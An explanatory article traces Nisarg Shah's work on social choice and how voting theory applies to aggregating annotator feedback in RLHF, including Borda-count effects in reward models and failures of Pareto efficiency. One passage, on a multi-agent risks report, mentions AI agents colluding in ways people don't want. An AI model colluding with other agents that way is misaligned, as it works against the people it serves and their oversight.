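# Nisarg Shah on social choice and AI alignment from diverse human feedback

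## Up to 2023: RLHF and Shah's work on voting and fairness

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. It has deep roots in economics, and its standard applications are elections and the division of goods. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values. The two subjects overlap because developers train language models on the judgments of many people, who disagree on many questions. The formula that combines their judgments works as a voting rule, even if nobody chose it as one.

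Nisarg Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, came to this problem through research on voting. He completed his doctorate under Ariel Procaccia at Carnegie Mellon University in 2016, spent a year at Harvard and joined Toronto in 2017. According to his curriculum vitae, he has also been research lead for ethics of AI at the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society since July 2022. In 2024 he won the Computers and Thought Award, which the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) gives to outstanding young scientists. The citation highlights his use of social choice in the theory of algorithmic fairness (IJCAI, 2024). At that year's conference, he said he was turning from fairness to the broader problem of value alignment (Patel, 2025, *Interview with Nisarg Shah*). Shah and his co-authors developed their theory for purposes other than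 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a model on human judgments. The University of Toronto's *Publications* page for him lists some eighty conference papers by early 2025, none with a title about RLHF.

### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that score well under a reward learned from people's judgments. Developers use it because people are far better at recognizing an acceptable answer than at saying what makes it acceptable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts from a language model that has already had some fine-tuning.

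Developers first collect comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. If annotators rank several responses at once, developers often break the ranking into pairs.

Next, the developers fit a reward model, a function that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. If r(y) is the score of response y, then

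P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

If two responses have equal scores, an annotator has a 50% chance of choosing either one. The chance of choosing the higher-scored response is 73% if the gap is 1 and 95% if it is 3. Developers fit the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing a sum with one term for each comparison, log(1 + exp(−(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one))). The term is close to zero if the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and large if it scores much lower. The fitted function can also score responses that no annotator has seen, which the next step requires.

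Finally, the developers adjust the language model itself to maximize

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities over responses have moved from their starting values. The penalty keeps them from moving too far as training raises the model's score, and a larger β weakens the penalty.

The Bradley–Terry formula has one score for each response and no term for the annotator. Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers and 70 pick the first. They may all share one standard, which each has a 30% chance of misapplying, or 70 may firmly hold one view and 30 the opposite. Either way, the data are the same, and so is the fitted gap in scores, ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The usual statistical interpretation is the first one, in which annotators are interchangeable and a conflicting label is a noisy observation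 of a truth they share.

The last step can then turn a majority into near unanimity. In the idealized solution, training multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(β × the gap in their scores). If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, β = 1 reproduces the 70–30 split among the annotators, while β = 5 makes the first answer about 69 times as likely as the second. That is a good result if the 30 votes were mistakes, but if they came from a minority with a different view, the model now almost never gives the answer those people wanted. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent deployments go further, with developers taking the majority label on each pair before fitting anything and discarding the size of the split as noise. The method has a good record on tasks where evaluators largely agree. The trouble is confined to questions where they disagree, and for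 those it is not obvious what a correct label would be.

### Votes as evidence and votes as wishes

Voting theorists have long viewed elections in two ways, which Shah described in the interview with Patel. In the first, voters want different things, no preference is right or wrong, and the aim is a good trade-off. In the second, some candidate really is best for the country, each voter has a noisy perception of who that is, and the aim is to cancel out the noise. He thinks the truth lies in between, since people want different things and are also misinformed about which candidate would deliver them. Shah was talking about democracy, but the distinction applies fairly well to annotators too. They may disagree about a chatbot's arithmetic because some of them are mistaken, and about how blunt it should be with a grieving user because they want different things.

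Shah has worked on both. One of his early papers, written with Ioannis Caragiannis and Procaccia in 2013, is *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* It is reasonable to treat votes as noisy evidence if the question has a correct answer.

Where there isn't, a rule needs some other standard to meet. The classical approach is to write down axioms, which are precisely stated properties that an aggregation rule should satisfy. Pareto efficiency is one of the weakest: if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must not put B above A. Condorcet consistency is more demanding. It requires the rule to select any option that beats every other option by a strict majority in head-to-head comparisons. Shah (2022) lists it first among the example axioms in *Distortion in Social Choice & Beyond*, a tutorial on voting rules.

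Pareto efficiency doesn't settle the choice between two options if even one person disagrees with the rest. Condorcet consistency does settle a 51–49 split, in favor of the 51, however weak their preference. Both axioms depend only on how each person ranks the options.

### Distortion

Suppose 100 voters choose between two options, A and B. For 51 of them, A is worth 0.51 and B is worth 0.49, so they only slightly prefer A. For the other 49, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. Majority voting picks A, which has a total utility of 51 × 0.51 = 26.01. The total for B is 51 × 0.49 + 49 × 1 = 73.99, about 2.8 times as much.

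The ballots were counted correctly, but they don't contain the information that would have favored B. Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein named this loss "distortion" in 2006. A voting rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable total utility and the total utility the rule achieves when it sees only limited preference information, usually rankings. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the best option. Asking people for their utilities would supply the missing information, but most people find it much harder to put a number on an option than to say which of two they like better.

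Distortion became one of Shah's main lines of research, and he co-wrote the standard survey of its first fifteen years, *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021). Many of the results there assume that utilities are normalized, so that each voter's are nonnegative and add up to 1 across all the options, as in the example above. Without some such limit, rankings alone guarantee nothing, because a single voter might care a million times as much as everyone else put together.

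Plurality elects whichever option the most people put first. Even with the normalization, its distortion grows in proportion to m², where m is the number of options. The winner must be the favorite of at least 1/m of the n voters, and each of them must value it at 1/m or more, so its total utility is at least n/m², while no option's total can exceed n. More surprisingly, no deterministic rule improves on this growth rate. The survey proves this with an electorate in which m − 2 options share the first places equally and the other two each come second on half the ballots. Whichever option the rule elects, the few voters who rank it first may value all options equally, while half the electorate may place half its utility on a second-place option that the rule did not elect.

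The Borda count does even worse, with unbounded distortion. It scores an option by how many pairwise comparisons it wins across all voters. Suppose half the voters rank four options A, B, D, C and the other half rank them C, B, D, A. B wins two comparisons on every ballot, while A and C each win three on half the ballots and none on the rest, so Borda elects B. If every voter values only their first choice, B is worth nothing to any of them.

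Choosing the winner by a suitable lottery can reduce the expected loss to the order of √m, and no lottery based on rankings can do better. In 2022, Shah, Soroush Ebadian, Anson Kahng and Dominik Peters found a rule that achieves this rate up to a constant factor.

Assuming that voters and options are points in a space, as on a political map, has a much larger effect on distortion. The distance between a voter and an option measures how bad that option is for the voter. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so a voter who is close to one option must also be fairly close to its neighbors. Anshelevich and colleagues report that under this assumption the best deterministic rule has a distortion of exactly 3, for any number of voters and options. This was a conjecture until 2020, when Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Shah proved it. Their rule uses only the voters' rankings.

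These are all worst-case figures, and a rule with very high distortion may do well on ordinary electorates. The gap between m² and 3 also shows how much any such result depends on the assumption about utilities. It is an empirical question whether people's tastes in chatbot answers are more like distances between points or like arbitrary numbers that add up to 1.

### A few questions about intensity

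In the example with 100 voters, it would have been enough to also ask each voter how much their favorite option is worth to them. The 51 would answer 0.51 and the 49 would answer 1. These answers guarantee a total of 26.01 for A and at least 49 for B, so B wins.

In *Every Bit Helps*, Ebadian and Shah (2025) worked out how far a few questions about utilities can reduce distortion. The paper won one of three outstanding paper awards at AAAI, a large AI conference, from more than 3,000 accepted papers. In their model, everyone's full ranking is known, and each person can be asked for the exact values of λ options. Earlier work had shown that one question per person brings the distortion down to the order of m, and that λ questions can't get it below the order of m^(1/λ) when there are at least about as many voters as options. Ebadian and Shah give a method that reaches this limit for any fixed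 λ. Its distortion is of the order of min(n, m)^(1/λ), where n is the number of voters and m the number of options, so the bound also improves when there are fewer voters than options. The method doesn't use a lottery or require utilities to add up to a fixed total.

With 1,000 options, at least as many voters and three questions, each voter first reports the value of their favorite option. The rule weights voters by these answers, so people with more at stake count for more. It then selects a roughly stable shortlist of 100 options, meaning that no group with much more than a hundredth of the total weight would unanimously prefer some outside option to everything on the list. Voters report the value of their favorite on the shortlist, and the rule reweights them by these answers and selects a shortlist of 10 in the same way. Voters then report the value of their favorite on that list. Each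 of a voter's three answers is a lower bound on the value of every option they rank higher. The rule adds up these bounds and elects the option with the largest total. Its guarantee grows like the cube root of the number of options, which is 10 here, compared with 1,000 for a single question.

Those figures leave out constants, which are not small. The theorem that supplies the shortlists guarantees stability only to within a factor of about 32, and that factor carries over into the bound. The result is about growth rates, so it doesn't guarantee an outcome within a factor of 10 of the best one in a real vote. It also assumes that people answer honestly. Because utilities have no upper limit, one person who reports an enormous number can decide the outcome. Ebadian and Shah point out two other limits. Their model doesn't count the effort of ranking, and the later questions depend on earlier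 answers, so the whole questionnaire can't be handed out in advance. They prove the same kind of bound for matching n people to n items, such as doctors to offices, where the distortion is at most λ × n^(1/λ).

RLHF is far from meeting these conditions, since its annotators are a small sample of the users and compare only a few of the possible responses. The practical suggestion is still attractive. Asking the right people a little about how strongly they prefer the right options can help more than any improvement in how the rankings are counted.

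### Fairness without adding people up

Maximizing total utility can leave a minority with nothing, and the total is meaningful only if 0.5 for one person is worth the same as 0.5 for another. Much of Shah's other work uses standards that avoid such comparisons. He brought this work together in *Pushing the Limits of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a 2023 paper for IJCAI's early-career track. He argued that notions of fairness from decades-old economics suit a wide range of modern algorithms.

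He introduces them with the simplest case, dividing goods such as milk or rice from a food bank. An allocation is proportional if each of the n people gets at least 1/n of the value they would place on having everything. It is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. Both conditions measure a person's share by that person's own values, so nobody has to weigh one person's pleasure against another's. Group envy-freeness extends envy-freeness to groups of equal size. The core extends proportionality to every possible group, requiring that no group could do better for its members with its proportional share of the resources. Shah adds group fairness, a condition from his 2019 work with Vincent Conitzer and others that implies all the rest. For divisible goods, choosing the allocation that maximizes the product of everyone's utilities satisfies all of these conditions.

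Most of the paper applies these ideas to other settings. One is the software that assigns reviewers to papers at large AI conferences. A research community that gets poor reviewers has a reason to leave and start its own conference. An assignment in the core removes that reason, because no group of authors could do better by reviewing one another's papers. Shah and his co-authors proved that such assignments exist when every paper has a single author, which is a serious restriction because AI researchers rarely publish alone. They also looked for recommendations that are envy-free for consumers and producers at once. They could guarantee a relaxed version of this if consumers agree on how to rank producers and producers agree on how to rank consumers.

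Classification needs a weaker standard because some applicants will always be denied a loan. Shah asks only that no group envy another on average. This standard includes familiar statistical tests of fairness as special cases and detects unfairness they miss. For example, a court algorithm could pass the usual test by granting bail to black and white defendants at the same rate, yet set higher bail amounts for one group. The remaining applications include clustering, which aims to place public facilities fairly, and participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget.

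Shah's main argument for the core is that it protects every group that might form, without anyone having to list the groups beforehand by race or sex. He writes that each of these fairness conditions, including the core, rules out one kind of harm, and that a good algorithm will have to satisfy several of them, at least approximately.

The paper does not mention RLHF. Shah gets closest to it in a short passage on automating moral decisions, where he applies the core to the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it, in which case it will kill one other person. Minimizing deaths would mean diverting it every time. The core requires a lottery that diverts the trolley with probability exactly 5/6, because the five are entitled to five-sixths of the decision and the one to the remaining sixth. Shah calls this an ethical position worth exploring.

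## 2024: the public case for treating alignment as collective choice

In October 2023, Shah was still talking about fairness. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decisions via Social Choice* (2023), the abstract of his talk in Berkeley, covered much the same applications as his IJCAI paper from that summer and did not mention alignment. By August 2024, alignment was part of his IJCAI keynote.

Shah's curriculum vitae lists two talks from the months between whose titles already connect social choice to AI. In April 2024 he gave "Using Social Choice Theory to Design Fair AI Systems" at the Vector Institute, an AI research center in Toronto. In June he gave "Social Choice for AI Alignment" at a retreat of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI systems. Only the titles of these talks seem to be public. Conitzer gave a talk with the same title as Shah's June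 talk, *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (2024), about which humans get to give feedback and how to weigh them when they conflict. Shah may have discussed similar questions, but that is a guess.

In May he sat on a Toronto panel about AI systems that people build to do harm, such as autonomous weapons. According to *Harming virtuously*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on the session, he warned that such systems act fast enough to escalate a conflict, fail in unpredictable ways and could let an attacker do large-scale damage. These warnings don't concern aggregation, but the panel came closer to that subject when it discussed international agreements, whose vague wording leaves engineers to make judgment calls that deserve wider public discussion.

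### The keynote and the interview

IJCAI (2024) published the abstract of the August keynote, "Democratic Foundations of Fair AI via Social Choice". In it, Shah wrote that societies have invented many systems for making decisions over millennia, from early councils to modern democracies, and that AI is the latest decision-making tool. He therefore planned to start from the mathematics of elections and resource allocation, extend it to classification, clustering and reinforcement learning, and then discuss alignment more broadly. He also proposed adapting to AI the mechanisms that make democratic government robust, though he does not name any in the abstract.

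He was more specific about RLHF in his interview with Patel the next day. A member of his group was exploring sortition, the random selection of people for a citizens' panel, as a way to choose annotators. It would provide a formal guarantee of how well the annotators' norms and values represent everyone else's. Shah had co-written a paper on the method, *Is Sortition Both Representative and Fair?*, in 2022. But he added that people also need a guarantee about the trained model. He said it was still an open question whether reinforcement learning can extend the guarantee about the annotators to the model.

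Shah does not want proofs for everything. A translation system can make a few errors without much harm, so good average performance is enough. But a single safety failure can be terrible, and he doesn't think a developer should release a model that affects people just because it seemed fair in every experiment. He also wouldn't trade today's systems for decision trees, which are easy to analyze but far less capable. He hopes for guarantees on systems powerful enough that people would choose them anyway.

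His complaint about regulation was similar to the panel's. AI laws give engineers almost no guidance on how to train a model, so individual data scientists inside companies decide, and Shah considers the decision too important to leave to them. He was advising AIGS Canada, a nonprofit that planned to hold town halls across the country to explain what AI is, collect people's informed views and take those views to policymakers.

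### What the tutorial contains

The most detailed material is a tutorial that Shah gave with Evi Micha, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard. Its University of Toronto page lists an online session in June 2024 at EC, a conference on economics and computation, and longer sessions in 2025 at AAAI and at AAMAS, a conference on software agents. In the 2024 slides, *Fairness in AI/ML via Social Choice*, Shah and Micha (2024) do not mention RLHF or language models. They argue that fairness criteria from social choice need only a list of the people concerned and their preferences, and so apply to almost any setting.

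One of their examples fits the problem of disagreeing annotators well. Three people share a system that repeatedly chooses between two actions. Two of them get a reward of 1 from the first action and 0 from the second, and the rewards are reversed for the third. To maximize the total reward, the system should always take the first action. To maximize the reward of whoever is worst off, it should take each action half the time. To maximize the product of the three expected rewards, which is p²(1 − p) when p is the probability of the first action, it should take the first action two-thirds of the time, so each side gets its way in proportion to its numbers.

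The part on federated learning, in which many parties train one shared model without pooling their data, comes closest to language models. Each party's utility is a constant minus the model's expected error on that party's data. A model cannot be divided among groups, so this version of the core scales down utilities instead. A group of 30% has a valid complaint only if some other model would give its members more utility even after multiplication by 0.3. Shah and Micha present a 2022 theorem by Bhaskar Ray Chaudhury and others showing that if utilities are concave in the model's parameters, the parameters that maximize the product of utilities are in the core. Large neural networks do not generally meet that condition. A model can also have low error on someone's data without giving answers that person would endorse.

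In October 2024 Shah joined a panel in Santiago de Compostela on cooperation between social choice experts, safety researchers and AI developers. Here too, only the title seems to be public. The panel was part of a workshop series on social choice for AI ethics and safety (SC4AI). The fullest published version of the case for treating alignment as collective choice came out of the series' first meeting, held in Berkeley on December 6–8, 2023. It has twelve authors, and Shah is not one of them.

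### The Berkeley position paper

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF already combines people's judgments, but in an opaque and possibly flawed way. They expect a deliberate method to be fairer, more accurate about facts because diverse groups miss less, and more widely accepted. Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a written list of principles, does not avoid the problem, since somebody has to choose the principles.

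In alignment, it isn't obvious what the candidates in an election should be. They could be all possible settings of the network's weights, but nobody could compare those. They could be a few sampled responses to a prompt, as in current practice, or every possible response, with people writing the one they would like best. Conitzer and colleagues also consider electing a lottery over responses. Always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, because any one answer leaves out something that matters to one side. A rule with several winners would let the model list, say, three answers that together represent the voters.

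They want feedback to be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. Free-form comments are natural and informative, but the methods of 2024 could not use them in training. Asking people to sort responses alphabetically would be natural and usable but would reveal nothing about their values. One proposal is to let people choose between comparisons, ratings and free text, and have a language model convert their feedback into numerical ratings. A second model would then learn to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a new response.

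The main proposal for combining the feedback is reinforcement learning from collective human feedback, which has two versions. In the first, a jury ranks the same set of responses, an explicit voting rule merges the rankings into one, and the developers fit the reward model to the result. In the second, the developers predict the ratings of a large simulated sample that represents the population, and combine those ratings into the reward. A more radical design drops fine-tuning. When a user sends a prompt, the system generates many candidate responses and holds a simulated election among them. These are all sketches, and the paper reports no experiments.

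Some textbook properties of voting rules matter more for chatbots than for elections. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, and someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If the 52% split evenly, the Indian restaurant wins a plurality vote with 48%. A rule is independent of clones if adding a near-duplicate of one option can't change whether one of the other options wins, or which one. A chatbot's sampled responses are often near-duplicates. Conitzer and colleagues note that the Borda count, which some standard forms of RLHF implicitly use, badly violates this condition.

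Another concern is strategic feedback. Suppose an evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest rating would produce an average of 5. Answering 0 instead would lower the average to 4, closer to the 3 the evaluator wants. The median is 6 either way, so a developer can remove this incentive by using the median.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn everyone's rankings into one collective ranking. He required a rule to work for any combination of individual rankings and to return a complete ranking with no cycles. He also required Pareto efficiency and "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which means that the collective order of A and B may depend only on how each person orders them. He proved that with three or more options, only dictatorships meet all these requirements. In a dictatorship,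 the collective ranking places A above B whenever one particular person prefers A to B.

Abhilash Mishra had applied the theorem to RLHF in 2023, as evidence of a fundamental limitation. Conitzer and colleagues draw a milder lesson, which is that any acceptable rule must give up some independence and let opinions about C affect the order of A and B. Many rules do this, and they can disagree completely. In the paper's example, 23 people rank three options:

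| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count elects C, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The head-to-head majorities form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The ranked-pairs method drops the narrowest of these victories, A's win over B, and elects B. All three rules count every voter equally. A developer who picks one of them, or minimizes a formula that amounts to one, is making a choice that the ballots alone do not determine.

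Inconsistency can also arise without rankings. Suppose a model should give an answer only if it is both safe and helpful. One evaluator finds an answer safe but unhelpful, a second finds it helpful but unsafe, and a third finds it both safe and helpful. Majorities then hold that the answer is safe, that it is helpful, and that the model should not give it. A common remedy is to choose the consistent set of conclusions closest to what people reported.

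Arrow's theorem does not cover rules that use numerical ratings, such as the second version of the Berkeley proposal. But adding up ratings requires the comparisons between people that Shah's work on fairness had deliberately avoided.

### Is RLHF enough like an election?

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (April 2024), Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig questioned how directly such results apply. They compared the social choice and RLHF settings and argued that the differences affect what well-known theorems mean for RLHF.

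RLHF differs greatly from an election, where every voter can consider the same short list of candidates. A small sample of users compares a few of the practically unlimited possible responses, different annotators see different pairs, and the reward model has to generalize to everything else. Arrow's theorem and most results on distortion assume complete rankings of a fixed list.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) removes the mismatch by definition. It treats every response up to some maximum length as a candidate, which makes the list finite, and treats the model as a rule that turns everyone's rankings into a probability for each response. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 fragments each, and no annotator could rank them all. The paper cites Dai and Fleisig in support of viewing alignment as social choice, which is reasonable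 because one can accept the comparison and still doubt that social choice theorems transfer unchanged.

Conitzer and colleagues cite Dai and Fleisig once, in a list of recent work, and do not discuss the objection, but their proposals answer part of it. A jury that ranks one short list is holding an ordinary election, so the known theorems apply to its ranking. If the juries are representative, the difference between annotators and users also matters less. Generalization remains a problem because developers must still fit a reward model to the juries' rankings, and Conitzer and colleagues do not prove that the fitted scores keep the good properties of the voting rule. Holding the election when the user sends a prompt avoids this step but relies on predicted votes, which they hope will be accurate as long as the people, prompts and responses resemble those in the training data. Shah's remark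 about guarantees on the input and the output concerns the same gap, which nobody had closed in 2024.

### Whose values count

Developers who choose a voting rule must also decide who gets a vote. Conitzer and colleagues start with the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system will affect. Since developers can't ask all of them, they could draw a representative sample, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children and animals would need others to speak for them. Developers had mostly recruited evaluators through crowdwork platforms and contractors, and Conitzer and colleagues say this choice deserves much more discussion.

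Votes also need not count equally. Developers might give more weight to experienced evaluators, or less to people who copy one another. Such weights are much easier to defend when a question has a right answer than when people simply want different things. Correcting feedback for human biases carries a related danger. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind a biased answer correspond to anything real, and whether someone could abuse such corrections to remove inconvenient opinions.

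People who disagree don't always need a common answer. A group that can't agree on a restaurant can split up, and each country could train a system on its own citizens' feedback. This seems clearly right for a chatbot's tone, since one user's preference for bluntness doesn't affect the others. It works less well for a government that needs a single system for all its citizens. Separate systems may also have to interact, and those with different goals may come into conflict.

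*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and many co-authors, including Shah, covers dangers of this kind. The group distinguishes miscoordination, where AI agents with compatible goals fail to work together, from conflict, where their goals differ, and from collusion, where they cooperate in ways people don't want. Human disagreement is mainly a source of conflict. Agents that each serve their own user faithfully can still do damage when the users want incompatible things, because aligning each agent with its user doesn't resolve the users' dispute.

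## 2024 and 2025: testing RLHF as a voting rule

Conitzer and colleagues mentioned in passing that some standard forms of RLHF implicitly use the Borda count. Over the next two years, other researchers worked out when this is true and how much it matters. Shah did not write any of the papers below, but several of their authors have worked with him, including Micha, Procaccia and Daniel Halpern.

### The Borda count inside the reward model

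Halpern and colleagues show that, for one prompt and a fixed list of responses, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks the responses exactly by Borda count. This result assumes that the developers know what share of annotators prefers each response in every pair, and that they can give each response any score, independently of the others.

The proof is short. The fitted scores minimize the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to any one score r(y) must be zero. This gives

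average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula and z is a response drawn at random in the same way as the comparisons. The right side is the share of comparisons that y actually wins, which is its Borda score. The left side is the share that the fitted model predicts. It is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo published the underlying identity in 1929 in a paper on scoring tournaments. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell carried the result over to RLHF in 2023.

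Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by 3 to 2. But B wins seven comparisons in all (two against A and five against C), while A wins six and C two, so B wins the Borda count. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these 15 comparisons puts B about 0.31 above A and 1.55 above C:

| Pair | Share of annotators | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
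| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts the wrong win rate for every pair but matches each option's average. A wins 60% of its comparisons in both columns, and B wins 70%. If β = 5 and A and B start out equally likely, the last step of training makes B about 4.6 times as likely as A, although most annotators prefer A.

The result violates Condorcet consistency, since A beats every rival head to head. It also violates majority consistency, which requires a rule to rank an option first if more than half the voters do. It is less clear whether B is a bad choice, since two of the five annotators put A last and nobody puts B last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broad acceptability over narrow majorities, and they note the classic complaint that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

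The effect of near-duplicates is harder to defend. If three paraphrases of B are added to the example and annotators split evenly between the four versions, A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but each version of B now wins only 58%, because most of its comparisons are against the other versions. A comes first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proposed in 2025. It places responses in a geometric space, gives each one a weight equal to the share of the space that lies closest to it, and multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses, so responses close to many others count for less. Someone still has to choose the space, which determines what counts as a paraphrase.

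Developers who take the majority label on each pair before fitting get a different rule. Each response's score then depends only on how many other responses it beats, which is the Copeland rule. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so A wins. A preprocessing step that looks like noise removal can change the winner.

### When scores depend on features

Real reward models can't set each response's score independently, because they must also score responses that nobody has compared. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest version of this restriction, in which each response's score is a weighted sum of its known numerical features and the developers choose only the weights. This matches a reward model built by freezing a language model's internal representation and training one final layer on top. The paper assumes that each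 annotator also ranks responses by some weighted sum of these features, and that the developers see everyone's full ranking.

The main theorem is that any rule that picks weights by minimizing a convex loss over the comparisons violates Pareto efficiency on some set of rankings, under mild conditions. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions. Such rules also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires a rule to return a ranking if it agrees with the majority on every pair and some choice of weights can produce it.

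The first failure is surprising because Borda is Pareto efficient. If everyone prefers one response to another, the first does at least as well against every third response and also wins their direct comparison. The proof shows how shared weights destroy this guarantee. Call the two features bluntness and accuracy, and take three responses:

- a has bluntness 2 and accuracy 1
- b has bluntness 1 and accuracy 1
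- c has bluntness 0 and accuracy 0

Two-thirds of the annotators rank a over b over c, and the rest rank c over b over a. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are evenly spaced, at about 0.94 for a, 0.47 for b and 0 for c. Bluntness alone can account for this spacing, so it gets a weight of 0.47 and accuracy gets a weight of zero.

Now add a near-copy of each response. The copy of c is very slightly less blunt than c and, by an even smaller amount, more accurate. The majority likes bluntness but cares far more about accuracy, and the minority simply dislikes bluntness, so everyone prefers the copy. The fitted weights still come almost entirely from the large disagreements among a, b and c, and they put the copy below c. Correcting this would mean changing weights that affect every other comparison, while leaving it costs almost nothing, since two nearly identical responses get nearly identical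 scores under any moderate weights. With free scores, the developers could just raise the copy's score. (The published proof gives the majority a set of weights under which it would actually prefer c. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, noticed the slip and say that it is easy to correct.)

The harm in this example is tiny because a model trained on such scores would output c and its copy almost equally often. Exact agreement among many annotators is also rare. The theorem matters more as a sign that a guarantee for the voting rule need not hold after the fitting.

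Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give it a more practical reading by treating written principles as the voters. With three principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, unanimity is common, and a reward model that prefers the answer that is worse on all three has clearly failed. They also explain why the failure happens. When voters disagree about a pair, a large gap in scores in either direction increases the loss. Disagreement therefore sets a budget for the size of the weights, and the comparisons with the most influence on the loss use up most of it.

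Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto efficiency can still fail with more flexible scores, whether these are polynomials of any fixed degree or the output of a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. Their examples need more responses as the model grows, so a large enough model can avoid the failure on any particular list of responses. They also show that weighted sums satisfy Pareto efficiency, under suitable assumptions, if the comparison data is chosen so that the differences between compared responses have equal length and point evenly in all directions. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail with such data.

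Ge and colleagues tried to repair the rule. Fitting to majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto efficiency. In their setting, no rule that uses only the majority winner of each pair can be Pareto efficient. Sometimes no choice of weights can match all the majorities, and whichever ranking the rule then returns, some electorate with the same majorities unanimously rejects part of it.

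Their own rule therefore also uses the list of unanimous pairs. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each position to the response with the most head-to-head victories among those that some choice of weights could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies Pareto efficiency, majority consistency, pairwise majority consistency and winner monotonicity, which means that moving the winner up someone's ranking never makes it lose. It runs in polynomial time, and Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the majorities and unanimous pairs from samples. They present it as a way to think about RLHF and do not claim that it performs better. The rule fixes only the order of the responses, but the last step of training depends on how far apart their scores are.

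Nasipuri and colleagues ask how far the scores must depart from a weighted sum to satisfy the axioms. They add a separate adjustment to each response's score and look for the smallest total adjustment that satisfies them. New responses have no adjustment, so a deployed model must score them with the weighted sum alone. For this reason, the researchers also penalize the weighted sum for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset with real labels from individual annotators, this produced 16.12% fewer violations than ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting, a modest gain.

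### Does one label per pair solve the problem?

It is odd that RLHF works so well if it fails such basic tests. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the failures disappear under the conditions in which developers collect data in practice. They assume that exactly one person compares each pair of responses to a prompt, though different people may label different pairs and the labels may form a cycle. They also let each response have its own score, which avoids the problem with shared weights.

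If each pair of responses gets only one label, every pair splits 1–0, and the Borda count adds up victories, as the Copeland rule does. A response that beats all its rivals has the most victories and comes first. Xiao and colleagues conclude that RLHF satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency, and they offer this as an explanation of its success. They find the assumption of one label per pair plausible because a second label for each pair would double the cost.

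However, the theorem concerns the recorded labels, and each pair has only one, so a single annotator decides the majority. In the example with five annotators, suppose developers send each pair to an annotator chosen independently at random. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. B wins both of its comparisons with probability 40%, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24% of cases. So although A beats every rival among the five annotators, it will probably not come first in the data, and fitting the data faithfully can't correct this.

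Collecting more prompts doesn't help either. Suppose the assumption holds for each of 1,000 nearly identical prompts, with one label per pair. A reward model that can't tell the prompts apart fits the pooled labels, of which about 600 rank A above B and 400 rank B above A. This is the original 60–40 split, so B wins again.

The evidence for the assumption is also weaker than it looks. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2022 description of its method, in which a labeler ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. If one person ranks the whole list, there are no cycles and no disagreement, and the theorem implies only that RLHF can recover that person's ranking. A simpler explanation for RLHF's good record on tasks where people mostly agree is that almost any sensible voting rule does well there.

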